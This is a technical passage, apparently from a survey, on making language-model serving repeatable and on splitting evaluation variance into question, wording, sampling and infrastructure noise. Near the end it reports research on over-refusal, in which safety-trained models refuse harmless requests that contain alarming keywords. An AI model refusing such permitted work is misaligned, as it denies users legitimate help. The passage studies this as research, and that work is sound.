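The system in *LLM-42* keeps the ordinary fast kernels and relies on position invariance, a property that most of them already have. A position-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order for every request in a batch of a given size, so a request's result is repeatable as long as the batch size stays the same.

LLM-42 first generates a run of tokens, say 64, in ordinary batches whose size varies with the load. It then checks those tokens by running them through the model again together, in a pass of fixed size, padding the input with dummy tokens if the answer ends early. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If the first difference is at the 40th token, the server keeps the first 39, uses the check's result as the 40th, discards the rest and generates again from there. Every check adds at least one token,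 so the process cannot get stuck. The server also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the check, because small numerical differences could otherwise affect later tokens even where the text matched.

Checking is much faster per token than generating, because a GPU can process known tokens in parallel but must generate new ones in sequence. Users mark which requests need repeatable output, and only those are checked. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 reached by ordinary serving. In another test, more than half of the marked requests needed no correction.

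How well this works depends on how often the model's tokens flip. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of quickly generated tokens that LLM-42 had to discard. The share was 18% for Qwen3-8B, 24% for the larger Qwen3-32B, and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that near-ties between experts may explain the highest figure.

Each of the prototype's checks briefly stops every request on the server, including requests that do not need checking. The server also cannot reuse cached text from earlier turns of a conversation, which is an especially serious drawback for agents.

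MarginGate, the system by Chu and colleagues whose flip rates appear in the previous section, checks only the steps where the top two tokens have close scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite its result for Llama-3.1-8B, where checking 18.56% of the steps was enough to restore identical answers.

### The same batch size every time

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, uses position invariance more simply. It makes every batch the same size, so there is nothing to check or discard. It processes each prompt alone. When it generates tokens, it always runs a batch of 256, and if only 100 requests are active, it fills the other 156 places with dummy entries.

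In ordinary serving, the results of two operations can depend on a request's place in the batch. CoRun handles this by adding partial results from different GPUs in a fixed order and by not splitting attention sums during generation. It also ties random draws to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so sampling with a recorded seed gives the same tokens when the request moves.

Across three large models, CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gains were smallest on a workload in which a few long answers were still being generated after the rest had finished, so most of the batch was padding.

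With a single active request, CoRun became slower than vLLM's invariant mode once it padded the batch beyond 64 places. Prompts also have to wait for each other. In one test that began with 256 requests, the system spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts before generating answers. That delay is acceptable for an overnight benchmark run but not for a chat service with uneven traffic.

Zhao and colleagues support their claim of repeatability with a proof and a test. The proof shows that if two runs agree up to one token, they also agree on the next, provided that the kernels have the stated properties. In the test, 32 prompts gave identical results on all three models, whether run alone or in a batch of 32. But each answer had at most eight tokens, and answers can match for much longer than that without any remedy, as Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Feynman did for 102 tokens.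 The test also required the token probabilities to match exactly, which makes it more sensitive than the short answers suggest, but longer answers would be more convincing.

### Choosing the kernels in advance

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the batch still affects the result because the engine uses it to choose which kernel to run or how many pieces to split a sum into. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the fast kernels and makes these choices independent of the batch.

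The Detent system analyses the program that selects kernels and finds the fewest values that an operator must fix to stop the batch from influencing the selection. Llama-3.1-70B needed six fixed values and Qwen3-30B-A3B needed nine. A tuner then tries permitted settings on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the fastest. Tuning took between 10 and 20 minutes. The chosen settings stay the same while the server runs.

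On those two models and both engines, Detent's median latency per output token was 8 to 11% higher than that of ordinary serving. The engines' own deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent. Some of this gap arose because servers were overloaded and their queues kept growing, but in two comparisons without that problem, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

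Xin and colleagues also checked whether load changed the answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. With ordinary SGLang, the Qwen model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. With SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed. Detent was about as accurate as that mode.

Detent can slow down when traffic differs from what it was tuned for. When the researchers used settings tuned for chat to process long documents, the Qwen model took 4.17 times as long per token at one load, and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. The output stays repeatable, and an operator can retune the system to recover the speed, but new settings may split the sums differently and so produce different text. Someone also has to supply batch-invariant kernels and write the selection rules in Detent's own language.

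### Training the model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty change the model instead of the server. If near-ties cause the flips, a model with fewer near-ties should flip less often, at no extra cost when it runs. They fine-tuned small models (gave them a short period of further training) with a penalty for small gaps between the top two tokens, a method called margin regularisation:

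$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr).$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two highest logits are $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$. The penalty is zero once the gap between them reaches the margin $m$, so it doesn't affect confident predictions.

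They measured how much batching changed the gap between the top two logits and set the margin $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of that change. They argue for doubling it because the top logit may fall while the second rises. But the measured change in the gap already includes both movements, so the doubling is better read as extra caution. Training was also most efficient at this margin in their experiments.

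On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the training cut token flips by 35%, and the share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, with bigger drops at larger margins. More than a third of the answers still changed, so the method can't replace the others. The remaining flips had the same median gap as before, which means training made vulnerable steps rarer but did not make those that were left any safer.

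The training experiments used very small models, with at most about half a billion weights, so the trade-offs for a large model are unknown. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it cannot help someone reproduce the outputs of an existing model.

### How far the price fell

The main serving methods report these costs against ordinary serving on their own test systems.

| Source | What it measured | Ordinary | Repeatable | Ratio |
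|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | time for 1,000 short answers, 8-billion-weight model | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6 |
| *LLM-42*, January 2026 | median wait in chat, 2% of requests marked | 2.15 s | 2.21 s | 1.03 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | one generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 32.6 ms | 1.7 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | median time per output token, 70- and 30-billion-weight models | – | – | 1.08–1.11 |

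The ratios can't be compared directly. LLM-42's low figure applies when only 2% of requests are repeatable, while the other systems make every request repeatable. The tests also used different measures, models and loads, which can affect the ratio more than the method does. For example, invariant kernels took 1.6 times as long as ordinary ones in the lab's test, but 4.6 times as long (88.4 milliseconds against 19.4) in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

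Even direct comparisons give conflicting results. In its own tests, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads when every request needed repeatable output, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's deterministic mode.

The closest to a fair comparison comes from Xin and colleagues, Detent's developers, who ran several systems with the same 8-billion-weight model on the same type of GPU. Compared with ordinary serving, the median wait was 39% to 49% longer with SGLang's deterministic mode and 3.5% to 5.1% longer with Detent. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent even when only 2% of requests used its check. The developers had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, but their adaptation was within 1.1% of the original's speed in the tests of waiting time. SGLang's deterministic mode, the older approach, was also 1.76 times as fast on the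 newer version as on the old one.

On this evidence, the extra time needed for repeatable serving fell from roughly 50% or more in September 2025 to about 10% in late 2026. Only a well-tuned server with steady traffic achieves the lower figure.

### What to fix and record

All these methods assume that some conditions stay the same. CoRun's guarantee, for example, covers one set of weights on one kind of hardware, with one software version and one way of dividing the model among GPUs. Someone who wants to reproduce a run later should fix and record the following:

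- the exact version of the weights, including any compression, preferably with a hash of the files
- the versions of the serving engine, kernel library and driver, and the type of GPU
- the number of GPUs that share the model and how they divide the work
- the number formats for weights, arithmetic and cache
- the batch mode and its settings, such as CoRun's padded size or Detent's tuned values, and whether the cache was empty at the start
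- the temperature, the other sampling controls and the sampling seed of every request
- the full text that the model received, including the system instructions and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins
- for an agent, the container image, its memory and processor limits, and everything that its tools returned.

Some of these items can undo a guarantee without any visible error. Xin and colleagues warn that in one common use of 8-bit numbers, the engine sets a single scaling factor from the whole batch, so other people's requests can again change the result even if every kernel adds in a fixed order. The number of GPUs matters because it changes how the engine groups partial sums. Researchers have built kernels that follow the same tree of additions for any number of GPUs, but neither CoRun nor Detent includes them.

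Even a complete record does not make a run repeatable if the recorded conditions no longer exist. People who use a hosted model usually can't see its kernels or batch mode, and the provider may replace the weights or software without changing the model's name. A saved seed then won't reproduce the run, because $W$ or $C$ has changed. The user can still keep the old outputs as evidence of what the model did. Downloading open weights and keeping the software avoids this problem for as long as the hardware lasts.

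Live websites also make runs hard to repeat because their content changes. An agent that looks up a train fare on Monday may find a different fare on Tuesday, so its input has changed even if the model and server are identical. A tester can save the pages and play them back, which works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If a new version of the agent opens a page that wasn't saved, the tester has to build a working copy of the site or accept that the run can't be repeated.

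### Keeping the spread of answers

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference hides most of what a model might do. Their objection is strongest against testing a model with one greedy answer per question. The paper compares this practice with drawing many samples and reports that single answers underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail, and that some dangerous responses appear only in repeated sampling.

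If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt in 1% of random samples, greedy decoding will normally never show it, however often the tester repeats the run. With 300 random samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95%.

A tester who draws those 300 samples with recorded seeds on a repeatable server can replay any harmful answer exactly. On an ordinary server the same seed might give a harmless answer the second time, because a small change in the probabilities can alter which token a random draw selects.

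Xin and colleagues show that runs can be made repeatable in practice. They drew 512 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models, and every answer came out identical when replayed with different batches and different use of the cache. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than in ordinary serving.

SGLang's deterministic mode did less well in the same study. Its seeded answers were repeatable when every request in the batch used temperature sampling, but they changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens. A tester who relies on recorded seeds should replay some of them alongside requests with other sampling settings before trusting the rest.

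## Finding which source the variation comes from

Besides replaying old runs, a repeatable server lets a tester find out why a system's answers vary. The tester holds everything fixed except one source of variation and measures how much the results change. On an ordinary server, changes in load would affect the measurement of every other source.

### Five sets of runs

The tester takes a set of questions with known correct answers and runs each question many times under five conditions.

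| Condition | Server | Choice of tokens | Wording | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | repeatable | one fixed seed | original | nothing should vary |
| (b) | ordinary | greedy | original | infrastructure nondeterminism without sampling |
| (c) | repeatable | many seeds | original | sampling noise alone |
| (d) | ordinary | many seeds, each used at least twice | original | sampling and infrastructure together |
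| (e) | repeatable | one fixed seed, then several more | equivalent rewordings | sensitivity to wording |

Condition (a) checks the experiment itself. If its outputs differ, something the tester believed was fixed is still changing, and the other comparisons mean little until the tester finds it. The test Zhao and colleagues ran on CoRun is a good model for this check because it used sampling, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. Running the same check with greedy decoding gives the baseline for (b). Any variation that appears when greedy runs move from the repeatable server to the ordinary one comes from the infrastructure.

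Only the sampling seed changes between (a) and (c). Each answer needs its own seed, as Ali (2026) explains in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. If all the questions in one pass share a seed, they also share the sampler's random numbers. A draw that favours the letter B at one step then favours it in every multiple-choice answer that gives its letter at that step, so some questions tend to be right or wrong together. Ali found such links in the run with a shared seed and none in 12 runs with separate seeds.

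Condition (d) is the closest to normal use, and reusing each seed makes it much more informative, because when the same seed gives two different answers, the infrastructure must have caused the difference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports this kind of test on OpenAI's API. Over thousands of answers with fixed seeds, differences were rare and occurred mostly at a few token positions.

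For (e), the tester has to compare pass rates over several seeds, because changing the wording changes the model's probabilities, and the same random numbers can then pick different tokens by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to wording, ran each wording of each question only once, so it treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

With agents, the tester also has to keep the environment fixed, including the memory limits that changed scores in Anthropic's experiment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends freezing the retrieved documents, the agent's memory and the list of tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also replaces the tools with ten simulated ones that always return the same output for the same input.

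The scoring can vary too, which can be tested by scoring the same saved outputs again. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one set of answers to school mathematics problems using three rules for finding the final number in each answer. The measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%, depending on the rule.

People who use a hosted model can rarely run the whole experiment. OpenAI's interface has no seed setting for GPT-5.2, according to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), so an outsider can only repeat a request and measure the combined variation from several sources.

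### Why greedy and sampled effects do not add up

Adding the infrastructure effect measured in greedy runs to the sampling noise measured on a repeatable server can greatly overestimate the total variation. Suppose a model reaches a near-tie between two tokens, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. The model might pick the right token half the time with greedy decoding on an ordinary server, because of rounding, and half the time with sampling on a repeatable server, because of the random draw. With sampling on an ordinary server, both sources are present, but the model is still right half the time, so its answers vary no more than they would with either source alone.

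If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a result with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 in all three cases, and no pass-or-fail result can have a variance of 0.5. Under sampling, the infrastructure can therefore change many individual answers without increasing their variance. A tester who finds the same variance in (c) and (d) can't conclude that the infrastructure had no effect, which is why the reused seeds matter.

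Greedy decoding also produces different texts from sampling, with near-ties between tokens in different places. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise with ten seeds and the effect of wording with 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. Both figures are useful, but they describe the model under different settings, so they can't be added to give the total variation.

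### Question noise and within-question noise

Even a model that never varies has an uncertain score, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. Question noise is the variation that comes from the choice of questions, and within-question noise is the variation between attempts at the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance:

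$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_x\bigl(\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]\bigr) + \mathrm{E}_x\bigl(\operatorname{Var}[A \mid x]\bigr).$$

Here $A$ is the result of one attempt and $x$ is the question. The total variance equals the variance of the pass rates across questions plus the average variance of repeated attempts at one question. If question $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and the average over $N$ questions is $\bar p$, this becomes

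$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

For a model with 70% accuracy on 500 independent questions, the total variance of one answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{0.21/500} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points either way.

This total is the same however the variance divides between question noise and within-question noise. One model might always pass the same 350 questions and fail the other 150. Its score would never change between runs, and all its uncertainty would be question noise. Another might have a 70% chance of passing each question. Its score would vary by about 2 points from run to run, and all its uncertainty would be within-question noise. Wang therefore criticises benchmarks that take their error bars only from reruns. Those error bars are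 correct for someone who cares only about those exact questions, but for everyone else they leave out question noise.

To estimate the two parts from $K$ attempts per question, the tester needs a small correction, because chance makes the observed pass rates $\hat p_i$ look more different than the true ones:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2 - \frac{\hat w}{K}.$$

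The within-question variance is $\hat w$ and the question variance is $\hat q$. The correction matters most when comparing two models. In one such comparison with five attempts per question, Wang found that omitting the correction gave a typical error of 70% in the question variance, even with 2,000 questions.

Keeping the result for each question, not just the overall scores, is also important. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five attempts, estimates of within-question noise had about 500 times as much variance when they were based on the five overall scores as when they were based on the individual results.

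Two attempts per question are enough for a rough estimate of the within-question variance. If $p$ is the probability of success on a question, two attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the variance is about half the share of questions on which they disagree. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, unintentionally included such a pair, because two of its configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. At temperature zero, the first attempts disagreed on whether the task passed in 113 of 980 tasks, which gives a within-question variance of about 0.058.

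### When repeating is worth the cost

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance of a single attempt. This share is called the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agents. Repeating runs reduces only the remaining variance, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by just 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

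Wang reports a seemingly opposite result, that within-question noise is usually larger than question noise. This is mainly because Wang compares pairs of models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference between them, while the random variation between attempts remains. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from question noise was about a sixth of that from within-question noise.

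Temperature also affects where the noise comes from. On one programming benchmark, Wang found more question noise at temperature 0.2 and more within-question noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most of their models. Repeats are therefore a poor way to make one model's score more precise at a low temperature, but a good way to detect a small difference between two similar models.

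### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 500 questions and two equivalent wordings of each, A and B. The tester runs thousands of seeds per question on the repeatable server, so the correction for few attempts is negligible, and gets the following pass rates.

| Number of questions | Pass rate, wording A | Pass rate, wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
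| 275 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overall average is 70%, so the total variance of one answer is again 0.21. The part that comes from differences between questions is

$$\frac{275(0.3)^2 + 75(0.7)^2 + 150(0.2)^2}{500} = 0.135.$$

Wording affects only the 50 questions in the third row, whose pass rates lie 0.4 above or below their average. It contributes 50 × 0.4² / 500 = 0.016. The average variance between attempts with the same question and wording is

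$$\frac{50(0.9 \times 0.1) + 100(0.5 \times 0.5)}{500} = 0.059.$$

The three parts add up to 0.21, as they should.

The tester now moves to the ordinary server and runs every seed twice. The pass rates stay the same, but in 3% of the pairs the two runs give different results. Half of that, 0.015, is the variance from infrastructure, and the remaining 0.044 of the 0.059 comes from sampling.

The wording effect also has two parts. Wording A scores 74% overall and wording B 66%, so each is 4 points from the average. This shift, shared across questions, has a variance of 0.04² = 0.0016. The other 0.0144 comes from wording effects that differ between questions. The last column below assumes that the tester picks one wording at random and uses it to ask each of the 500 questions once.

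| Source | Variance of one answer | Share | Share of the variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| differences between questions | 0.1350 | 64.3% | 13.4% |
| wording, shift shared by all questions | 0.0016 | 0.8% | 79.3% |
| wording, effects that differ between questions | 0.0144 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| sampling | 0.0440 | 21.0% | 4.4% |
| infrastructure | 0.0150 | 7.1% | 1.5% |

The shared shift contributes the least variance to a single answer but by far the most to the benchmark score, because averaging over 500 questions divides the variance in every other row by 500 and does not reduce the shared shift's variance. The standard error of the score is 4.5 points, while the usual formula gives about 2.

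Making the server repeatable would stop the 3% of disagreements but would not narrow these error bars. The pass rates would be the same, so the 0.015 would appear in the sampling row instead of the infrastructure row.

### Error that more questions cannot remove

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this kind of accounting to real tests, including those in which one language model grades another. The variance-components model treats each result as a sum:

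$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m + \text{interactions} + \epsilon + \rho.$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The next terms are the shifts due to question $i$, wording $v$, temperature $h$ and model $m$, which may be the model under test or the one acting as judge. Interactions are effects of particular pairs, such as a wording that worsens results on only some questions. The term $\epsilon$ is what remains for each combination, and $\rho$ is the difference between repeated calls with identical settings.

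A small pilot study that tries the combinations gives the variance of each term. The tester can then predict the error of a larger test with $N$ questions, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats. The main terms are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\phi}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_\lambda}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{NV} + \dots + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{NVMR}.$$

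Adding questions reduces only the terms with $N$ in the denominator. The terms for wording and judges don't change, so a test with one wording and one judge looks more and more precise even though part of its error never shrinks.

Messing's main result is that this hidden part is large. In tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the whole pipeline. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches. This result applies to people who want a conclusion that holds beyond one setup. The narrower interval is reasonable for someone who will only ever use one judge and one wording.

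The largest source of variation differs from test to test. In the safety ratings, the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance of the score, while the direct effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for 2.7%.

The MMLU figure also depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing left out a fifth wording, which did not ask for a letter, because the length limit cut off many of the answers it produced. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variation due to wording to 70%.

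The statistical model has no term for the server, so $\rho$ combines sampling noise with infrastructure nondeterminism. A tester who wants to separate them still needs to reuse seeds.

### Sixty thousand agent runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest of these studies of run-to-run variation in agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automatic tests score. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results to it. They ran each combination of model and scaffold ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at zero, which produced 60,000 trajectories in total.

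Within each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run, which could easily be luck. At temperature zero, the six standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points. The paper's abstract describes them as exceeding 1.5 points, but only three did.

The study did not separate infrastructure from sampling. It ran (b) and (d) above, but not (a) or (c), and it did not use repeatable serving. The greedy runs exclude sampling, so their variation must come from the servers or from the environment in which the agents ran their commands, but the study's design does not separate these two. The runs at normal temperature mix all three sources.

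The results support the warning against adding effects. The greedy runs varied more than the sampled runs in four of the six pairs and equally in the other two, whereas the sampled runs should have varied more if the sources added up. Each standard deviation is too uncertain for any single difference to mean much, but there is no sign that sampling added to the spread. Greedy decoding also changed the average solve rate. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

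These agents were less consistent than the models that Zhou and colleagues tested on short programming problems. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. About 37% of tasks therefore had mixed results, compared with about 20% in the earlier study.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. The calculation covers random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, but not variation from the choice of tasks, so an improvement detected this way may not carry over to new tasks.

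### How attribution goes wrong

Even a model's average greedy score can be far from what users get at the normal temperature, as DeepSWE-preview's results show. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat one greedy run as the model's true answer.

Hidden caching has the opposite effect, making a system look too stable. If a provider or a test program stores whole answers and reuses them for identical requests, the repeats agree perfectly because the model ran only once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such caching would break their statistical model and that they had no way to check for it. Automatic retries can also hide variation. A test program that quietly resubmits a request after an error or a badly formed answer reports only the successful attempt, so the tester should log every call.

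A hosted model may change between Monday's greedy runs and Tuesday's sampled ones, and the tester would then attribute the effect of the new version to sampling. Running the conditions in random order over the same period prevents this. A change of serving engine is also easy to miss, because many researchers do not report which one they used. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

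Repeats made close together may share the same disturbance. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes eight runs of a search program that used a hosted model, with the program's seed and starting samples fixed. Scores still differed on 23 of 120 tasks. Most of the variation came from a shift of about 1.6 tasks that affected a whole run, so extra repeats within that run could not average it out. The paper attributes the differences to the provider's replies, but some of the differences may be ordinary sampling noise, because the program's seed did not control the provider's sampling.

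Estimates from too few repeats can be almost meaningless. A standard deviation from $n$ runs has a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 24% for ten runs and 50% for three. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete reruns of an agent based on Kimi 2.6 gave a standard deviation of 0.70 points, while rerunning only the judge on saved trajectories gave 0.79. The complete reruns also used a fresh judge each time, so they should have varied at least as much as the judge alone. The agent's settings may have differed between the two tests, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

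Comparing only average scores can hide the variation, as the MATH500 results showed. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found the same in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of generating them one by one.

### Errors that never vary

Comparing runs cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as the lawyer's non-existent case. In the invented example, 75 questions fail in every run, whatever the seed, server or wording. They account for half of the 150 wrong answers in an average run but add nothing to the rows for wording, sampling and infrastructure. They raise the variance between questions only because other questions pass. If the model failed all 500 questions every time, every row of the table would be zero.

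Only a test against correct answers can find such errors. A later section uses such a test to measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts.

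## Testing how behaviour changes with the input

With a repeatable server and a fixed seed, only the input can change a given model's output. Training does not guarantee that the model will treat a reworded question as the same question, although the person rewording it usually does.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit a set of examples, and usually many rules would fit them equally well. Suppose every harmful request in a training set contains a word such as "kill" or "bomb" and no harmless request does. A model could learn to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, or it could learn to refuse requests that contain those words. Both rules give the right answer on every training example and on any test set that developers collect in the same way, but the second would also make the model refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a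 frozen process. Which rule a network learns can even depend on its training seed, a problem called underspecification that a later section covers.

The word list in this example is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found evidence that models can learn such shortcuts from safety training. Models trained on examples that opened with a fixed refusal sentence turned down more harmless requests than models trained on examples that gave only the reasons for declining. This happened even when the fixed opening contained no safety language. Varying the wording of the refusals reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the excess refusal, perhaps because a model can easily link one stock phrase to a few alarming keywords.

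An image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to see. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) attribute this to the network's reliance on a feature that matches the labels well but is unstable.

A model can also learn a goal or trait more broadly than its developers intended. If all its training examples come from one setting, they don't indicate whether what it learns should apply only there. In the clearest case, described later in this section, training a model on flawed code changed its answers on unrelated topics.

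### Choosing the changes and checking them

To test how a model responds to changes in the input, the tester first makes the server's output repeatable and then prepares several versions of each question. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as rewording the question, reordering the options, numbering them instead of lettering them, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Even tiny changes of this kind can affect it. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which adding an article to a category's definition changed how GPT-3.5 classified a question.

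Other changes should alter the answer, such as replacing a dose of 5 milligrams with one of 50. A test without such changes would give the highest score to a model that always returns the same output. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model is perfectly robust but useless.

The tester then has to check that each rewording keeps the meaning. Software can score how similar two sentences are, but it may give a high score to "Is it safe to take these together?" and "Is it dangerous to take these together?", which need opposite answers. It is safer to have two people compare the versions without seeing the model's answers.

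*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models a task about offensive language, using prompts that differed in how strictly they required an answer. Several models refused most often when the prompt did not require one, with Llama 2 7B refusing 60.9% of the time. But allowing a model not to answer changes the request itself, so this result is weak evidence that wording alone changes refusals.

An average over wordings also hides much of what the tester needs to know. If $p_{ij}$ is the pass rate on question $i$ with wording $j$, for $N$ questions and $V$ wordings, the mean and the worst case are

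$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{NV}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j p_{ij}.$$

The tester should report both, along with the share of questions whose answer changes between wordings. In the previous section's invented example, 50 of the 500 questions had a pass rate of 90% with wording A and 10% with wording B. Suppose instead that 25 of them had those pass rates and the other 25 had the reverse. Both wordings would then score 70% overall, so the averages would show no effect of wording, but the worst case would be 66%.

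Each wording needs several runs because decisions can differ by chance. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, however the user words it, a tester who tries ten wordings once each has about a 65% chance of getting decisions that don't all agree. The chance is the same for ten runs of a single wording, which is the baseline for comparison.

### Thirty ways to ask for a label

Errica and colleagues tested four language models on five text classification tasks. They prepared 30 versions of each task description, set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. They didn't use a server designed to give repeatable outputs, so a few of the changes they measured may come from the infrastructure.

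They call their main measure sensitivity. For an input $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of wordings for which the model chooses category $y$ out of $C$ categories:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln p(y \mid x).$$

Sensitivity is 0 if the model chooses the same category every time and 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. With six categories, an even split between two of them gives $\ln 2 / \ln 6 \approx 0.39$. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer can run it on unlabelled data.

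A companion measure, consistency, compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same category:

$$K(x,x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \bigl|p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\bigr|.$$

If a model is sensitive but consistent, rewording the task causes similar mistakes throughout a category, and a better prompt may fix them all. If it is inconsistent, the same rewordings cause different mistakes on different inputs, which suggests a problem with the model itself.

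No style of prompt gave the lowest sensitivity for every model and task. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3 70B had an average sensitivity of 0.157 with a simple task description. Adding one worked example per category cut this to 0.048, but adding detailed definitions of the categories raised it to 0.213. On a task about how committed a speaker is to a claim, detailed definitions cut Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.013. Developers who switch models can't assume that a stable prompt will remain stable.

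Errica and colleagues also used sensitivity to find and fix a fault in a prompt. Llama 3 had to sort questions by the type of answer required, and the ten most sensitive cases all had dates as answers, such as "When was Hiroshima bombed?" The correct category was "Number", but the prompt had not made this clear. Across 30 wordings of the task, the model classified these ten questions correctly in 152 of 300 attempts. After the researchers added one sentence explaining that dates count as numbers, it did so in 259. Because they had chosen the ten most sensitive cases, almost any change to the prompt might have reduced the sensitivity somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large shift towards the right category.

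*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can write many versions of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best. This makes trial and error hard to avoid when testing how behaviour changes with the input.

### The objection that scoring is to blame

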